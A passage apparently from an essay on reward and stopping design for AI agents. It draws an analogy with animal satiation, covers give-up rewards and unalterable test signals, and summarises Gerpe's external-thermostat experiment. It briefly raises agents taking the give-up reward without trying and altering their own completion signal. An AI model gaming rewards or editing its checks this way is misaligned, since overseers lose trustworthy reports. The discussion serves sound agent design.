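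A penalty for each step, included in the reward during training, is closer to an animal's metabolic energy use. It gives the agent a reason to stop before the limit, and that reason gets stronger as further searches become less useful. Too high a penalty would make the agent skip checks that its user would want.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, and reporting that it can't be done earns 0.1. If searching carries no penalty, the agent should report once its chance of success falls below 10%. Raising the reward for reporting to 0.5 would stop many wide searches much earlier, but the agent would also abandon difficult tasks it had a 40% chance of solving. Developers would have to check some reports, or agents could earn the smaller reward without trying.

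The signal that an agent has done enough should be hard for the agent to alter. In the water experiment, satiation depended on how much water reached the body, however it got there. An agent's stated confidence is more like taste, because it can be wrong about the result. Tests that the agent can run but not edit would be a better signal, although they would still miss errors they don't cover.

In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe tries to build something closer to an animal's internal state. Six linked thermostats run outside the model, and the harness describes their readings in the prompt without telling the model what to do. Gerpe tested the design on models from three providers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. With the full design, agents cooperated to different degrees with different opponents. But the test did not involve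 searching or stopping, and Gerpe leaves open whether the thermostats are necessary or the words describing them are enough to influence the model. An experimenter could test this by putting random readings in the prompt, described in the same words, and seeing whether the agents behave differently.
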